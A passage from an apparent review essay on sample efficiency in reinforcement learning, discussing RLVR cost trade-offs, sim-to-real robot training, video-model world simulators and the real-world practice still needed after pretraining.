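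Research on RLVR has a related gap. A method can reduce the resources needed to generate each answer or the number of answers the model needs, but a loss in one can cancel a gain in the other. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 reported gains on both. They propose measuring the total resources needed to reach a fixed level of quality, which would also suit agents.

### Whether simulation and pretraining solve the problem

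A skeptic could say that most of the problem has already gone away. Wu and colleagues trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and put it on the real robot, all in 35 minutes on one GPU. FlashSAC needed about 55 minutes. When simulated steps take very little compute and the policy works on the real robot, saving steps has little value, and faster updates matter more.

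Training in simulation works when the simulator is accurate enough, as it is for walking on flat ground. Threading a zip tie or seating a screw is hard to simulate because it depends on friction, flexible parts and fractions of a millimeter. *World-Gymnast* (2026) instead trains a robot policy inside a video model learned from real recordings, and reports that the policy did up to twice as well on a real robot as one trained in a software simulator. The paper also describes the cost of physical interaction as the fundamental bottleneck in robot learning. The recordings still had to come from real robots, though one collection can serve many tasks.

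Pretraining similarly moves much of the data collection to an earlier stage. Xu and colleagues' robots needed only minutes to hours of practice because a large model had already learned general movement skills, and models of this kind learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. The sample count for a new task leaves out those hours. A laboratory that already has such a model can reasonably ignore them, since they are shared across every task it trains. But the robot still has to practice the last, precise part of each task in real time, because Xu and colleagues' pretrained model was slow or failed there. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency would cut five hours of that practice to half an hour.
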